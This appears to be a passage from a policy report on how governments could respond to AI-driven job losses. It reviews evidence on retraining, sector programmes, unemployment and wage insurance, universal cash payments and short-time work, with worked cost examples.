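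Suppose a department needs ten new senior officials a year, and one recruit in 20 reaches that level after 15 years. It then has to hire 200 recruits a year. If AI lets it manage with 60, only three will be ready 15 years later, long after the ministers who made the saving have left office. The department could still fill all ten posts by promoting one recruit in six, but it would have to accept people it would previously have passed over. It could also hire from outside, but private employers are recruiting fewer young people into occupations exposed to AI too, so there may be fewer experienced people to hire.

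Britain's civil service has already become less junior. The two lowest grades shrank from 46 per cent of staff in 2010 to 24 per cent in 2025, while the two grades just below the senior civil service grew from 7 to 17 per cent. This is partly due to automation and partly because departments promoted staff to make up for low pay. The lowest grades are not the main route to the top, so their decline is less worrying than the fall in recruitment. The number of new entrants fell by over 30 per cent in the year to March 2025, probably because of recruitment freezes.

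AI could reduce the problem if it took over senior work as well, or if it helped recruits learn faster by giving them harder cases and immediate feedback. Nobody yet knows whether someone who has mostly checked AI's work becomes as good a judge as someone who has done the work. Hiring too many recruits now is easier to correct than hiring too few, because a department can let numbers fall later but can't go back in 2040 and hire the people it missed.

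Departments can protect this supply by funding some junior posts as training, even when AI could do the work more cheaply. In the example above, hiring 140 extra recruits a year into two-year training posts, at £40,000 per post per year, would cost £11.2 million a year. Recruits could decide a share of cases before seeing the AI's answer, then discuss any differences with an experienced official. The department could use the same cases to check the AI.

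## Retraining people whose jobs disappear

A secretary whose firm hands its office work to AI agents has to find a new employer, and perhaps a new occupation. Retraining is the most popular policy for helping workers like this, according to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*. How well it works depends heavily on the course and on how long the new occupation remains unaffected by AI.

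### Who could change occupation

Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) scores 356 American occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score gives equal weight to workers' savings, how well their skills fit other occupations, the density of jobs where they live, and their age. A larger share of workers aged 55 or over lowers the score.

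The measure of skills is an average of how closely an occupation resembles every other one, with more weight on occupations that are large and growing:

*T* = Σ *E* × *s* × (1 + *g*) / Σ *E* × (1 + *g*)

For each possible destination, *E* is the number of jobs, *s* the similarity of skills and *g* the growth that official forecasters expect from 2024 to 2034. Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, each with a million jobs. The clerk's skills match the first closely (0.9) and the second less well (0.5), but forecasters expect the first to shrink by 20 per cent and the second to grow by 20 per cent. The plain average of the two similarity scores is 0.70, but weighting them by forecast growth lowers it to 0.66. Because the weights rely on forecasts, the figure will be wrong if AI shrinks occupations that the forecasters expect to grow.

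About 37.1 million Americans work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for adaptability, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter. Women make up 86 per cent of the 6.1 million (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*).

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptability score (0–100) | Workers |
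|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries and assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interviewers who check eligibility for benefits | 59% | 18 | 156,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |

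The first three rows account for about five million of the 6.1 million. Clerical workers tend to have little saved and skills that fit fewer growing occupations, and many are near retirement or live where there are few employers. They are most concentrated in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and state offices employ many of them. A state that automates its own offices could therefore create some of the need for retraining.

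Not all of the 26.5 million could easily learn another job. Across occupations, exposure to AI correlates much more strongly with savings (0.59) than with transferable skills (0.23). An analyst with a year's salary saved can search for work longer than a receptionist can, but savings don't guarantee that there is a suitable job to find. Manning and Aguirre also score whole occupations, so a 28-year-old secretary in Chicago and a 61-year-old secretary in Laramie get the same score.

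### What ordinary courses achieve

David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, combined 56 randomised American studies of job training. Each place cost about $13,000. Being offered a place raised a person's chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their annual earnings by around $1,000. Anthropic reports that governments recovered more than half of their spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly broke even overall. An AI company would probably prefer to tell the public that retraining works well, which makes this lukewarm finding more believable.

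The courses took six months on average and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, welder and IT support technician, according to Work Shift, a newsletter on education and employment. Most trainees were young or poor, so the results are only a rough guide to what a course would do for an office clerk with 25 years' experience.

The main American programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Each year about 500,000 people enter its streams for disadvantaged adults and laid-off workers. About 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or only $2,500 each. The Labor Department tested the programme's predecessor in a randomised evaluation that began in 2011 and covered 28 areas. Some jobseekers could use only basic services, others also got one-to-one help from staff, and a third group got both and could apply for training money.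 The one-to-one help raised earnings over the next 30 months, but access to training money had no measurable further effect. The trial might have missed a modest benefit, because many people without vouchers found training elsewhere. But *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that later evaluations over ten years also suggest that the training did not improve outcomes.

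Jacobs and Canedy analysed 23 million records from the programme for 2017 to 2023. Among people whose jobs were recorded both before and after the programme, 45 per cent returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation. Only about 5 per cent of people received any training, because most came for help with their job search. Those who train choose from more than 75,000 courses without data that would let them compare results. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of participants end up in low-paid support roles such as nursing assistant.

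A retraining programme can report that 70 per cent of recent participants had a job within a year of leaving. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have found work without the programme.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the timing of gains

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, paid for longer training and supported people's incomes while they studied. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated its effect by using differences between the federal investigators who decided which groups of workers qualified. Some were more lenient than others, and cases were assigned to them almost by chance. Workers who qualified because they drew a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than similar workers who did not qualify, but by the end of the decade their annual earnings were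 no higher.

An average gain of $5,000 a year is large, even if it fades. The study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the income support, and the money may have helped by letting people wait for a better job. Roodman and Massenkoff consider the evidence on the programme limited, but think something similar deserves consideration for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. That would be hard to prove, since employers often can't say which layoffs AI caused. A scheme open to anyone laid off would cost more, but officials wouldn't have to decide whether AI caused each layoff.

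In 2018, the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from around the world. Average effects were close to zero in the first year and larger after two or three, especially for training. People on a course have less time to look for work, so at first they fall behind people who didn't enrol. This delay is a serious drawback for a government facing rapid job losses, because AI could start replacing workers in their new occupation just as the benefits of training arrive.

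### What the best programmes share

A few American programmes, known as sector programmes, do much better. Each trains people for one industry that is short of staff in its area. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised evaluations of four and found that earnings rose by more than a tenth in the weakest and more than a third in the strongest. MIT News reports that the gains came largely from getting people into better-paid jobs rather than simply into any job. The strongest programmes raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

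Suppose hospitals in a city cannot find enough technicians to maintain their equipment. A sector programme would ask the hospitals what a new technician must be able to do. It would test applicants' reading and mathematics, interview them, and admit those likely to finish. The course would last several months, and an adviser would help trainees who lost their childcare or whose car broke down. At the end, the hospitals would interview the graduates.

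Each part has a plausible purpose. Screening trainees leads employers to trust the certificate, and involving employers keeps the programme from teaching skills that nobody will pay for. A course of a few months costs a trainee less in lost wages than a two-year degree, and personal support keeps people from dropping out over problems unrelated to the course. The trials tested whole packages, so they don't show which part matters most. However, one-to-one help raised earnings in the federal trial without extra training money, which is some separate evidence that advisers help.

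Apprenticeships are also linked to employers, and Jacobs and Canedy find that they have the highest success rate in the federal records. But employers choose apprentices they expect to do well, so the high rate may partly reflect who was chosen. Only about 2 per cent of the programme's training involved an apprenticeship in 2023–24.

### Training for people from jobs exposed to AI

The most relevant American study found better results than the randomised trials did. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) matched people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Trainees from occupations with high exposure to AI gained about $1,470 in earnings per quarter, about 25 per cent less than trainees from other occupations. Those who aimed for another job with high AI exposure gained about $1,040, 29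 per cent less than those who trained for something more general.

The gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly six times the average in Roodman and Massenkoff's review. Part of the difference may come from the method, because caseworkers decide who gets training and may pick people with more drive than their records show. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed before and after the programme, so it can't show whether training helped anyone find work.

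In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues find that earnings gains for trainees from AI-exposed jobs rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. Programmes that build skills to complement AI contributed a smaller part of the gains. These findings are encouraging for clerks who want to become technicians, but they are also a reason to be careful with courses that only teach people to use AI.

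American employers struggled to find staff for much of that period. Hyman and colleagues suspect that a certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally pass over. If so, training would work worst in a wave of layoffs, when ministers would most want to expand it. Card and colleagues, however, found some evidence that programmes do more good in weak labour markets. Neither group studied a labour market in which AI was taking over large amounts of office work, so a government should not base its budget on either conclusion.

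### When a course pays for itself

A course that costs £8,000 and raises pay by £1,500 a year takes five years and four months to pay for itself. The table shows what happens over 20 years if the pay rise fades or AI takes over the new occupation.

| What happens to the extra £1,500 a year | Total gain over 20 years | When the course pays back |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts | £30,000 | In the sixth year |
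| It shrinks by 10 per cent a year | £13,200 | In the eighth year |
| It shrinks by 20 per cent a year | £7,400 | Never |
| It stops after four years because AI takes over the job | £6,000 | Never |
| It shrinks by 10 per cent a year, and each year AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending it | £7,800 on average | Never, on average |

In the last row, neither problem alone would sink the course, but together they do. Over a long career, the expected gain is roughly:

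*g* / [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)]

Here *g* is the first year's gain, *d* is the share by which the gain shrinks each year, and *p* is the yearly chance that AI takes over the job. If the gain does not shrink (*d* = 0), an £8,000 course stops being worthwhile once *p* passes about 19 per cent.

This calculation ignores the wages people give up while they study. A trainee who loses £10,000 of pay during the course would need 12 years to recover the full £18,000. The loss is smaller for someone who would otherwise have been unemployed. The finance ministry recovers only the extra tax and the savings on benefits. If these came to 30 per cent of the pay rise, or £450 a year, the ministry would need nearly 18 years to recover the cost of the course.

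Officials have previously retrained people for occupations that later became vulnerable. The first large federal retraining programme in the United States, created in 1962, trained 1.9 million people over the next decade. According to the Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, men typically learned trades such as welding and car repair, and women learned clerical work. The women who became secretaries had decades to use their training, but a woman who retrains for office work in 2027 may have only a few years.

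Nobody can forecast *p* well, but a ministry can limit the damage from guessing wrong. It could favour short courses and skills that several occupations use, and check after six months whether each group of graduates is finding work. If employers stop hiring them, the ministry should close the course to new entrants and move its funding elsewhere.

### Whether good programmes can grow

Screening makes sector programmes hard to expand. The trials chose by lottery among people who had already passed the screening, so they show real gains for those people but provide little evidence about the applicants whom the programmes turned away. If all 6.1 million of the Americans most at risk applied and programmes accepted one in five, about 4.9 million would not get a place. If programmes lowered their standards to admit more people, there would probably be more dropouts, and employers might trust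 the certificate less.

Attempts to copy the best programmes have often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff explain that it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) nevertheless argues that programmes could serve thousands more workers with shorter routes into jobs and stable, flexible funding. But shortened courses would need their own trials, because the successful trials tested the longer versions.

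Sector programmes also mostly serve low-paid workers. An accountant on $90,000 would gain little from a four-month course that leads to a $45,000 job. Roodman and Massenkoff warn that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes.

Even a programme that helps its own trainees may do little for total employment. Suppose a town has 50 vacancies for care assistants and 200 applicants. A course could train 50 of the applicants, and employers might hire all 50, but they would have filled the same number of jobs without the course. A trial that compared the trainees with the other applicants would measure the whole difference in their hiring rates as a benefit of the course.

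Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some jobseekers makes it harder for others to find work. Their experiment, published in 2013, varied the share of young French jobseekers who received intensive job-search help across 235 areas. Part of the participants' gains came from taking jobs that jobseekers without the help would otherwise have got, mainly where jobs were scarce. The experiment did not cover training, which can also fill posts that would have stayed empty. Retraining programmes should therefore prepare people for jobs that employers have failed to fill for months, and avoid occupations that already have a queue of qualified applicants.

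France has shown that a government can expand work-based training quickly. The number of apprentices more than doubled to one million in five years, mostly in higher education, after the government offered employers a large subsidy for each apprentice. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, uses France as a model in a paper that Work Shift summarises. But she warns that governments may pay for training that would have happened anyway, and the number of apprentices doesn't show how many earn more as a result.

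### If AI does most of the work

Relying on retraining becomes harder to justify as AI improves. A programme that takes a year to set up with employers and six months to teach produces its first graduates 18 months after the decision to start it. If the length of task that AI can complete kept growing at the recent pace for cyber tasks, it would increase about twelvefold in that time. By then, the employers who helped design the course might no longer want its graduates.

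Displaced workers would also crowd into the remaining jobs. Manning and Aguirre give the example of childcare, which has low exposure to AI. If many clerks retrained for it, they would lower pay and job security for everyone already in the occupation. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) raises the possibility of AI becoming "a general substitute for human labor". In that case, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, no retraining course could raise a worker's pay above the cost of the computing that does the same job.

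AI may change many jobs without taking all of them. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models how AI can automate a task, speed it up or make it simpler. Simpler tasks need less skill, which opens jobs to people who could not have done them before. For example, a warehouse worker might repair machinery with AI explaining each step. In the model's scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio between high and low wages falls by 24 per cent. Administrative jobs shrink a great deal, while construction and manufacturing become more important.

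These results suggest that helping people change occupations would be useful. But relative pay often falls in the occupations that gain the most workers, so a clerk who moves may not regain their old wage. The model also assumes that prices adjust until markets clear, so it is a better guide to wages than to mass unemployment. When Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of learning to use AI, which are highest for less skilled workers, the average wage gain drops from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. In their model, teaching people to use AI could therefore be very valuable. Hyman and colleagues find lower returns for people who train for AI-heavy occupations, but this does not contradict the model, because workers such as plumbers can learn to use AI in their existing occupations.

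Many firms adopting AI were retraining their workers instead of laying them off, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey cited in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). Retraining existing staff is easier than retraining outsiders because the employer knows which jobs it needs to fill, and the workers keep earning a wage while they learn.

Even if AI replaced only some jobs, the losses could overwhelm ordinary training. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which new jobs emerge but the number of workers still falls by 2 per cent. In the United States that is about 3.2 million people. Offering each of them a typical course would cost about $42 billion and, if the courses had the average effect, put 64,000 to 96,000 more of them in work. Roodman and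 Massenkoff conclude that effects of this size "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

Retraining is worth paying for when there are unfilled jobs to train for and good reason to expect those jobs to last. It can't be the main plan for mass unemployment, because it would leave most displaced workers without an income.

### What governments and companies began in 2026

The largest new American effort is RAISE US, a private nonprofit that started in June under Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana. By 29 October it had commitments of more than $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*). At $13,000 a place, $735 million would train about 57,000 people, or less than 1 per cent of the 6.1 million at greatest risk.

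RAISE US mainly aims to change how others spend their money. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes its first partnerships, with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas it supports an AI tool that guides people towards training and employers, and in Maryland it supports a fund for new ways of helping people change career. It is also building a national apprenticeship platform, designing incentives for companies to retrain staff, and working with researchers on trials of other support, including wage insurance.

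Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation are among the main backers of RAISE US. They know more than most about what AI will soon be able to do, but they also have an interest in public policy that lets them keep selling it. Large employers in the coalition could benefit from the incentives they help to design. RAISE US says that no corporate money will fund its Policy Lab, which turns the results of its pilots into recommendations. That is a useful protection, but the companies still help design the pilots.

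RAISE US also wants public funding to reward job outcomes instead of enrolment. This could backfire if states choose the wrong measure. Suppose 90 per cent of one college's trainees find work, but 85 per cent would have done so anyway. At another college, 60 per cent find work and 40 per cent would have without the course. The second college raises its trainees' employment rate by 20 percentage points, four times as much as the first, but a payment for every graduate with a job would favour the first.

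In a smaller federal scheme focused on AI skills, the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation propose to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. That would be $4 million per hub, enough to coordinate training but not to retrain many people.

Britain is aiming for much larger numbers. A minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Unemployment* (2026) says that every adult can take free AI training, and that the government hopes to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The government is investing £187 million in digital and AI learning. Even if all of it went to those 10 million workers, that would be less than £19 each, which may pay for a useful introduction to AI but would not retrain a payroll clerk as an electrician. Sector-based work academies, which combine short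 training with work experience, are closer to the programmes that have succeeded in American trials.

Singapore does more to cover the cost of studying. Its SkillsFuture scheme gave citizens aged 40 and over S$4,000 of course credit in 2024. In 2025 it began paying those on selected full-time courses an allowance of up to S$3,000 a month. An allowance lets someone with a mortgage take a long course, though it also makes a badly chosen course much more expensive for the government.

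Roodman and Massenkoff mainly recommend expanding one leading programme quickly for a specific group of workers and measuring the results rigorously. RAISE US could afford to do this for displaced clerks. If 10,000 of them passed the screening, a lottery could give 5,000 a place, at a cost of about $65 million. If annual earnings had a standard deviation of $20,000, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a gain of about $1,100 a year. Running it in several cities at once would also test whether the programme works outside the place where it began.

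## Income support and job protection

A clerk who wins a retraining place by lottery still has to pay rent while studying, and one who doesn't get a place may need help for longer. The best kind of help depends on how long the clerk will be out of work, which neither the clerk nor the government knows when the job ends.

| What happens to the worker | Main support | Condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
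| Finds a similar job within months | Unemployment insurance | Looking for work | Leaves out new graduates and most self-employed people |
| Finds a job at lower pay | Wage insurance | Taking a job | Gives nothing to people who find no job |
| Finds nothing for a year or more | Longer benefits, eventually at a flat rate | Usually looking for work | Pays people to search for jobs that may not exist |
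| Lives where paid work has become permanently scarce | Universal cash payment | None | Very expensive |

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's previous wage for a limited time. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Claimants generally need earnings spread over about a year, so a graduate who has never had a job gets nothing. Freelance and gig workers usually get nothing either, because the system is funded by employers' payroll taxes and they legally have no employer.

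These gaps matter more for AI than for an ordinary recession, because employers have so far cut hiring of young people more than they have dismissed staff. Anthropic suggests filling part of the gap with monthly payments if unemployment reached about 10 per cent. The payments would go to new entrants who have searched for work for some time without success and to people whose unemployment insurance had run out.

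Equitable Growth reports that almost 75 per cent of unemployed Americans who might have qualified for unemployment benefits in 2022 did not apply, partly because the rules are confusing and the forms are complicated. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and automatic extensions when layoffs rise. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also help them recruit members. Unions in Denmark and Sweden have long had close ties to unemployment funds, but American unions would start from a much weaker position because they represent just under 6 per cent of private-sector workers.

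Edwards (2026) considers health insurance the main obstacle to long-term support for unemployed people in the United States. Workers who keep a former employer's health plan must also pay the employer's share of the premium. Family cover through an employer cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF, or $2,250 a month, which is roughly as much as the average unemployment benefit. Doubling the length of unemployment benefits without dealing with this cost would leave many families uninsured.

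Longer or more generous unemployment benefits make people look less hard for work, which is the usual objection to them, but the effect is small. The economists Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in 2012 that each extra month of German benefits lengthened the average time out of work by three or four days. Benefits also give people time to find a job that suits them. After North Carolina cut the amount and length of its benefits in 2013, workers ended up in worse-matched jobs at lower wages.

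The objection is weaker still when jobs are scarce. If 300 people are competing for 100 vacancies, employers will fill nearly all of them even if some people send fewer applications. When vacancies outnumber job seekers, each person who waits leaves a post empty for longer. The economist Ioana Marinescu makes this argument in Fradkin and Benzell's podcast *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, and says that her research on the Covid-19 period supports it. A government could therefore lengthen benefits automatically as unemployment rises and shorten them as it falls.

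Long benefits also raise a problem of fairness. Suppose two people lose their jobs, one who earned £80,000 and one who earned £25,000. Paying the first person three times as much as the second is easy to defend for six months, because both have mortgages or rents that match their old pay, but it is much harder to defend in the third year. Anthropic would have payments move towards a common level the longer they last, which would also make it easier to replace them later with a basic income.

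### Wage insurance

Someone who gives up a long search and takes a worse job loses unemployment benefit at once, but may earn less for many years. Wage insurance pays part of the difference. The United States offered it until 2022 to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The payment was half of the gap between the old and new wage:

yearly payment = (old wage − new wage) / 2

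Payments lasted up to two years and could not total more than $10,000, so a worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

A worker who would refuse any job below $42,000 might accept one at $38,000, because the payment would bring the first year's earnings to $44,000. The payment also gives people more reason to search, because it makes every badly paid offer worth more. But people may settle for poor jobs and be stuck in them when the payments stop.

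In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive tested this with records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, two groups that should otherwise be nearly identical. But the rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, they made the same comparison among workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance.

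Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 (26 per cent) more in total, not counting the insurance payments. Nearly all of this gain came from going back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people ended up in worse jobs. They also found no sign that people moved into growing industries, which supporters of the policy had hoped would happen.

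They also find that the programme more than paid for itself. Eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over four years, or about 16 weeks. By a rough calculation, someone on $38,000 earns nearly $12,000 in that time and might pay $3,000 of it in tax. If the worker would otherwise have drawn $400 a week in benefits, the government saves another $6,500. The government therefore gains more than $9,000 in total, while the average recipient of wage insurance got about $5,600. But the saving depends on how long benefits last. Workers in the trade programme could draw them for up to three years if they trained, so a state that stops paying after 12 weeks would save much less.

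Solon and Gramm argue that past government efforts to ease such transitions did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else. The American results on wage insurance are good evidence against such a broad claim, but they come from a small programme that paid only about 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021. Experiments in Canada and Germany were less successful. Canada paid 75 per cent of the wage gap but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few managed it. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few did. Both rules look avoidable. The Canadian deadline would have excluded over 40 per cent of the eligible Americans who found work, because they took longer than 26 weeks.

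Expanding wage insurance to many more workers could cause problems that better rules would not fix. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. In the American programme, employers didn't know who was eligible, and fewer than 0.3 per cent of new benefit claimants qualified. If millions of people had wage insurance, they would also compete with one another for the same jobs, which would make the employment gain smaller than 8 to 17 points, though nobody knows by how much.

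### Transition insurance and its cost

Robert Litan of Brookings, an American think tank, has proposed versions of wage insurance since the 1980s. A brief he co-wrote (Brookings 2005) estimated that a national scheme would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or about $6 billion at today's prices. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (autumn 2026) presents a new, costed plan for protecting workers from disruption by AI.

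The cost of any such plan depends on how many people claim and how far their pay has fallen. If 500,000 Americans a year took lower-paid jobs and each received the old maximum of $10,000, the scheme would cost $5 billion a year. It would cost $30 billion if AI raised the number to 3 million, and $90 billion if the average pay cut also grew to $30,000 and the government removed the $10,000 limit.

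The old limits kept the programme cheap, but they would work poorly for many people displaced by AI. An analyst whose pay falls from $100,000 to $45,000 loses $110,000 over two years and would get back $10,000. One who found work at $60,000 would get nothing. Higher limits would fix this, but the largest payments would go to people who had been well paid, and many voters would object to that while unemployed cleaners lived on a minimum benefit.

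### Planning for two kinds of job loss

Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes two programmes because nobody knows whether AI will make people change jobs or leave many without work. AI Adjustment Insurance would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, training and wage insurance. The Digital Dividend would be a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became permanently scarce, the government would raise the dividend.

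Marinescu wants both in place before the damage is visible, because legislation is slow and people should know in advance that they are protected. The dividend matters most in the United States, where even food aid for adults without disabilities or children generally depends on working or looking for work.

A small dividend would do little for anyone who had just lost a salary. Its main value would be that the government would already have tested its list of recipients and its payment system. Paying $10 a month to each of America's roughly 270 million adults would cost about $32 billion a year. That is a lot to spend on a trial, but it is far less risky than starting with a payment people could live on. The political danger is that once a government sends money to every voter, parties may compete to raise the amount whether or not jobs are disappearing.

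### Paying only people displaced by AI

Adjustment insurance would require officials to decide who had lost their job to AI. Under the American trade programme, investigators assessed whole workplaces and approved about 61 per cent of applications. They often struggled to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. Marinescu suggests approving people whose occupation is highly exposed to AI and whose employer has recently invested in it, and accepts that some decisions would be wrong.

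Even fairly accurate officials would make many mistakes when judging who lost a job to AI. If 1,000 people lost their jobs, 200 of them because of AI, and officials judged 80 per cent of each group correctly, they would approve 160 of the 200 and also 160 of the other 800. Half the money would go to people who had not lost their jobs to AI, and 40 who had would get nothing.

The rule would seem arbitrary even if officials always applied it correctly. One clerk might lose a job because the firm bought an AI agent, another because the firm lost customers to a competitor that uses AI agents, and a third because the owner retired. All three would have the same rent to pay and the same poor job prospects. Employers' explanations for layoffs are already unreliable and could become more so, because blaming AI would get their former staff extra benefits at no cost to the firm.

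One argument for a separate scheme is that governments have chosen to let AI spread because they expect society to gain, so society owes something to those who lose, as it did with free trade. Benzell questions the comparison on the podcast because free trade required a change of policy, whereas AI would spread without one. It therefore isn't obvious that allowing AI to spread is a decision that calls for compensation. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* makes the more practical argument that workers can't wait for their industry to recover if AI has made it obsolete.

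That is a good reason for longer support, but it applies equally to coal miners and travel agents. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes AI-specific aid. Elmendorf, the former budget director, also prefers a scheme for people who lose their jobs for any reason, which would cost more but be simpler to run. A government that can't afford it could limit the scheme by length of service or size of pay cut, both of which appear in payroll records.

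### What a large cash trial found

If some people will never find another job, a benefit that makes them look for one wastes their time and the government's. Unconditional cash avoids this. OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, ran one of the largest trials of it from November 2020 to October 2023, giving $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random and $50 a month to 2,000 others. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois, were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $30,000.

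The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who got $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely than a comparison group to be working or looking for work, and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Excluding the payments, their own incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. Other adults in their households also worked less. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

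Most people therefore kept working nearly as much as before, and their households were much better off. Critics can fairly point out that each dollar of cash raised household income by less than 80 cents, because people earned less. That objection matters while employers need workers, but it would hardly matter if AI had taken the jobs.

No trial like this can show what a universal payment would do. Someone who knows the payments will stop after three years is unlikely to give up a career, but might if they lasted for life. Paying 270 million people could also change wages and rents, which a trial with one thousand recipients across two states cannot do. Outside funders paid for the trial, whereas a country would have to raise taxes, which might discourage work more than the payments did. Employers were also short of staff for much of the trial, so it shows how people behave when they can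 find a job.

The best evidence on a permanent payment to a whole population comes from Alaska, although the payment is too small to live on. The state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Local shops may have hired more people because residents had more to spend.

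### The arithmetic of a universal payment

Paying 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about 10 per cent of national income and more than two-fifths of current federal spending.

| Payment | Who receives it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a month | Every adult | $324 billion |
| $1,000 a month | Every adult | $3.24 trillion |
| $5,000 a month | Every adult | $16.2 trillion |
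| $1,000 a month | 10 million displaced workers | $120 billion |

The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. Americans report about $16 trillion of income a year on their tax returns, so an extra 20 per cent tax on all of it would roughly cover the $1,000 monthly payment. Someone earning $60,000 would break even, paying $12,000 and receiving $12,000, while people earning less would gain and people earning more would lose. The $3.24 trillion would be transferred between people rather than lost to the economy, but a 20-point rise in income tax would be among the largest in American history, and some people would respond by working less.

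A universal payment of $1,000 a month is also not much for someone who has lost a job. It is about a fifth of a typical full-time wage and less than the official poverty line for a single person. Paying everybody a typical wage, about $5,000 a month, would cost about half of GDP. Universal payments make little sense while only a small part of the workforce is displaced, because a targeted benefit can give far more to the people who need it for the same money.

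The $1,000 payment would be easier to afford if AI made the economy much larger. It would take 5 per cent of national income if output doubled and about 1 per cent if output grew tenfold, though the government would still have to find a way to tax that income. A sensible rule would tie the size of the payment to growth that has already happened, because a government that promised the money first could have to pay it even if the growth never came.

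### Keeping people in work

People also value work for its routine, company and status, which income support does not provide. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) lists income support as one of four kinds of possible response.

| Strategy | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the automation of jobs | Illinois bars colleges from using AI in place of community college teachers |
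| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | New York bills would tax firms that replace staff, or deny them subsidies |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm from lost work | Unemployment and wage insurance |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work | A shorter working week, or public ownership of AI wealth |

#### Short-time work

Under Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a firm in trouble cuts hours instead of staff, and the state pays childless workers 60 per cent of the take-home pay they lose. A worker whose take-home pay falls from €3,000 to €1,800 would get €720 from the state, for a total of €2,520. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. But the economists Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt estimated that about two-fifths of the unexpectedly good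 result came from employers' caution before the crisis, which had left them with few surplus staff.

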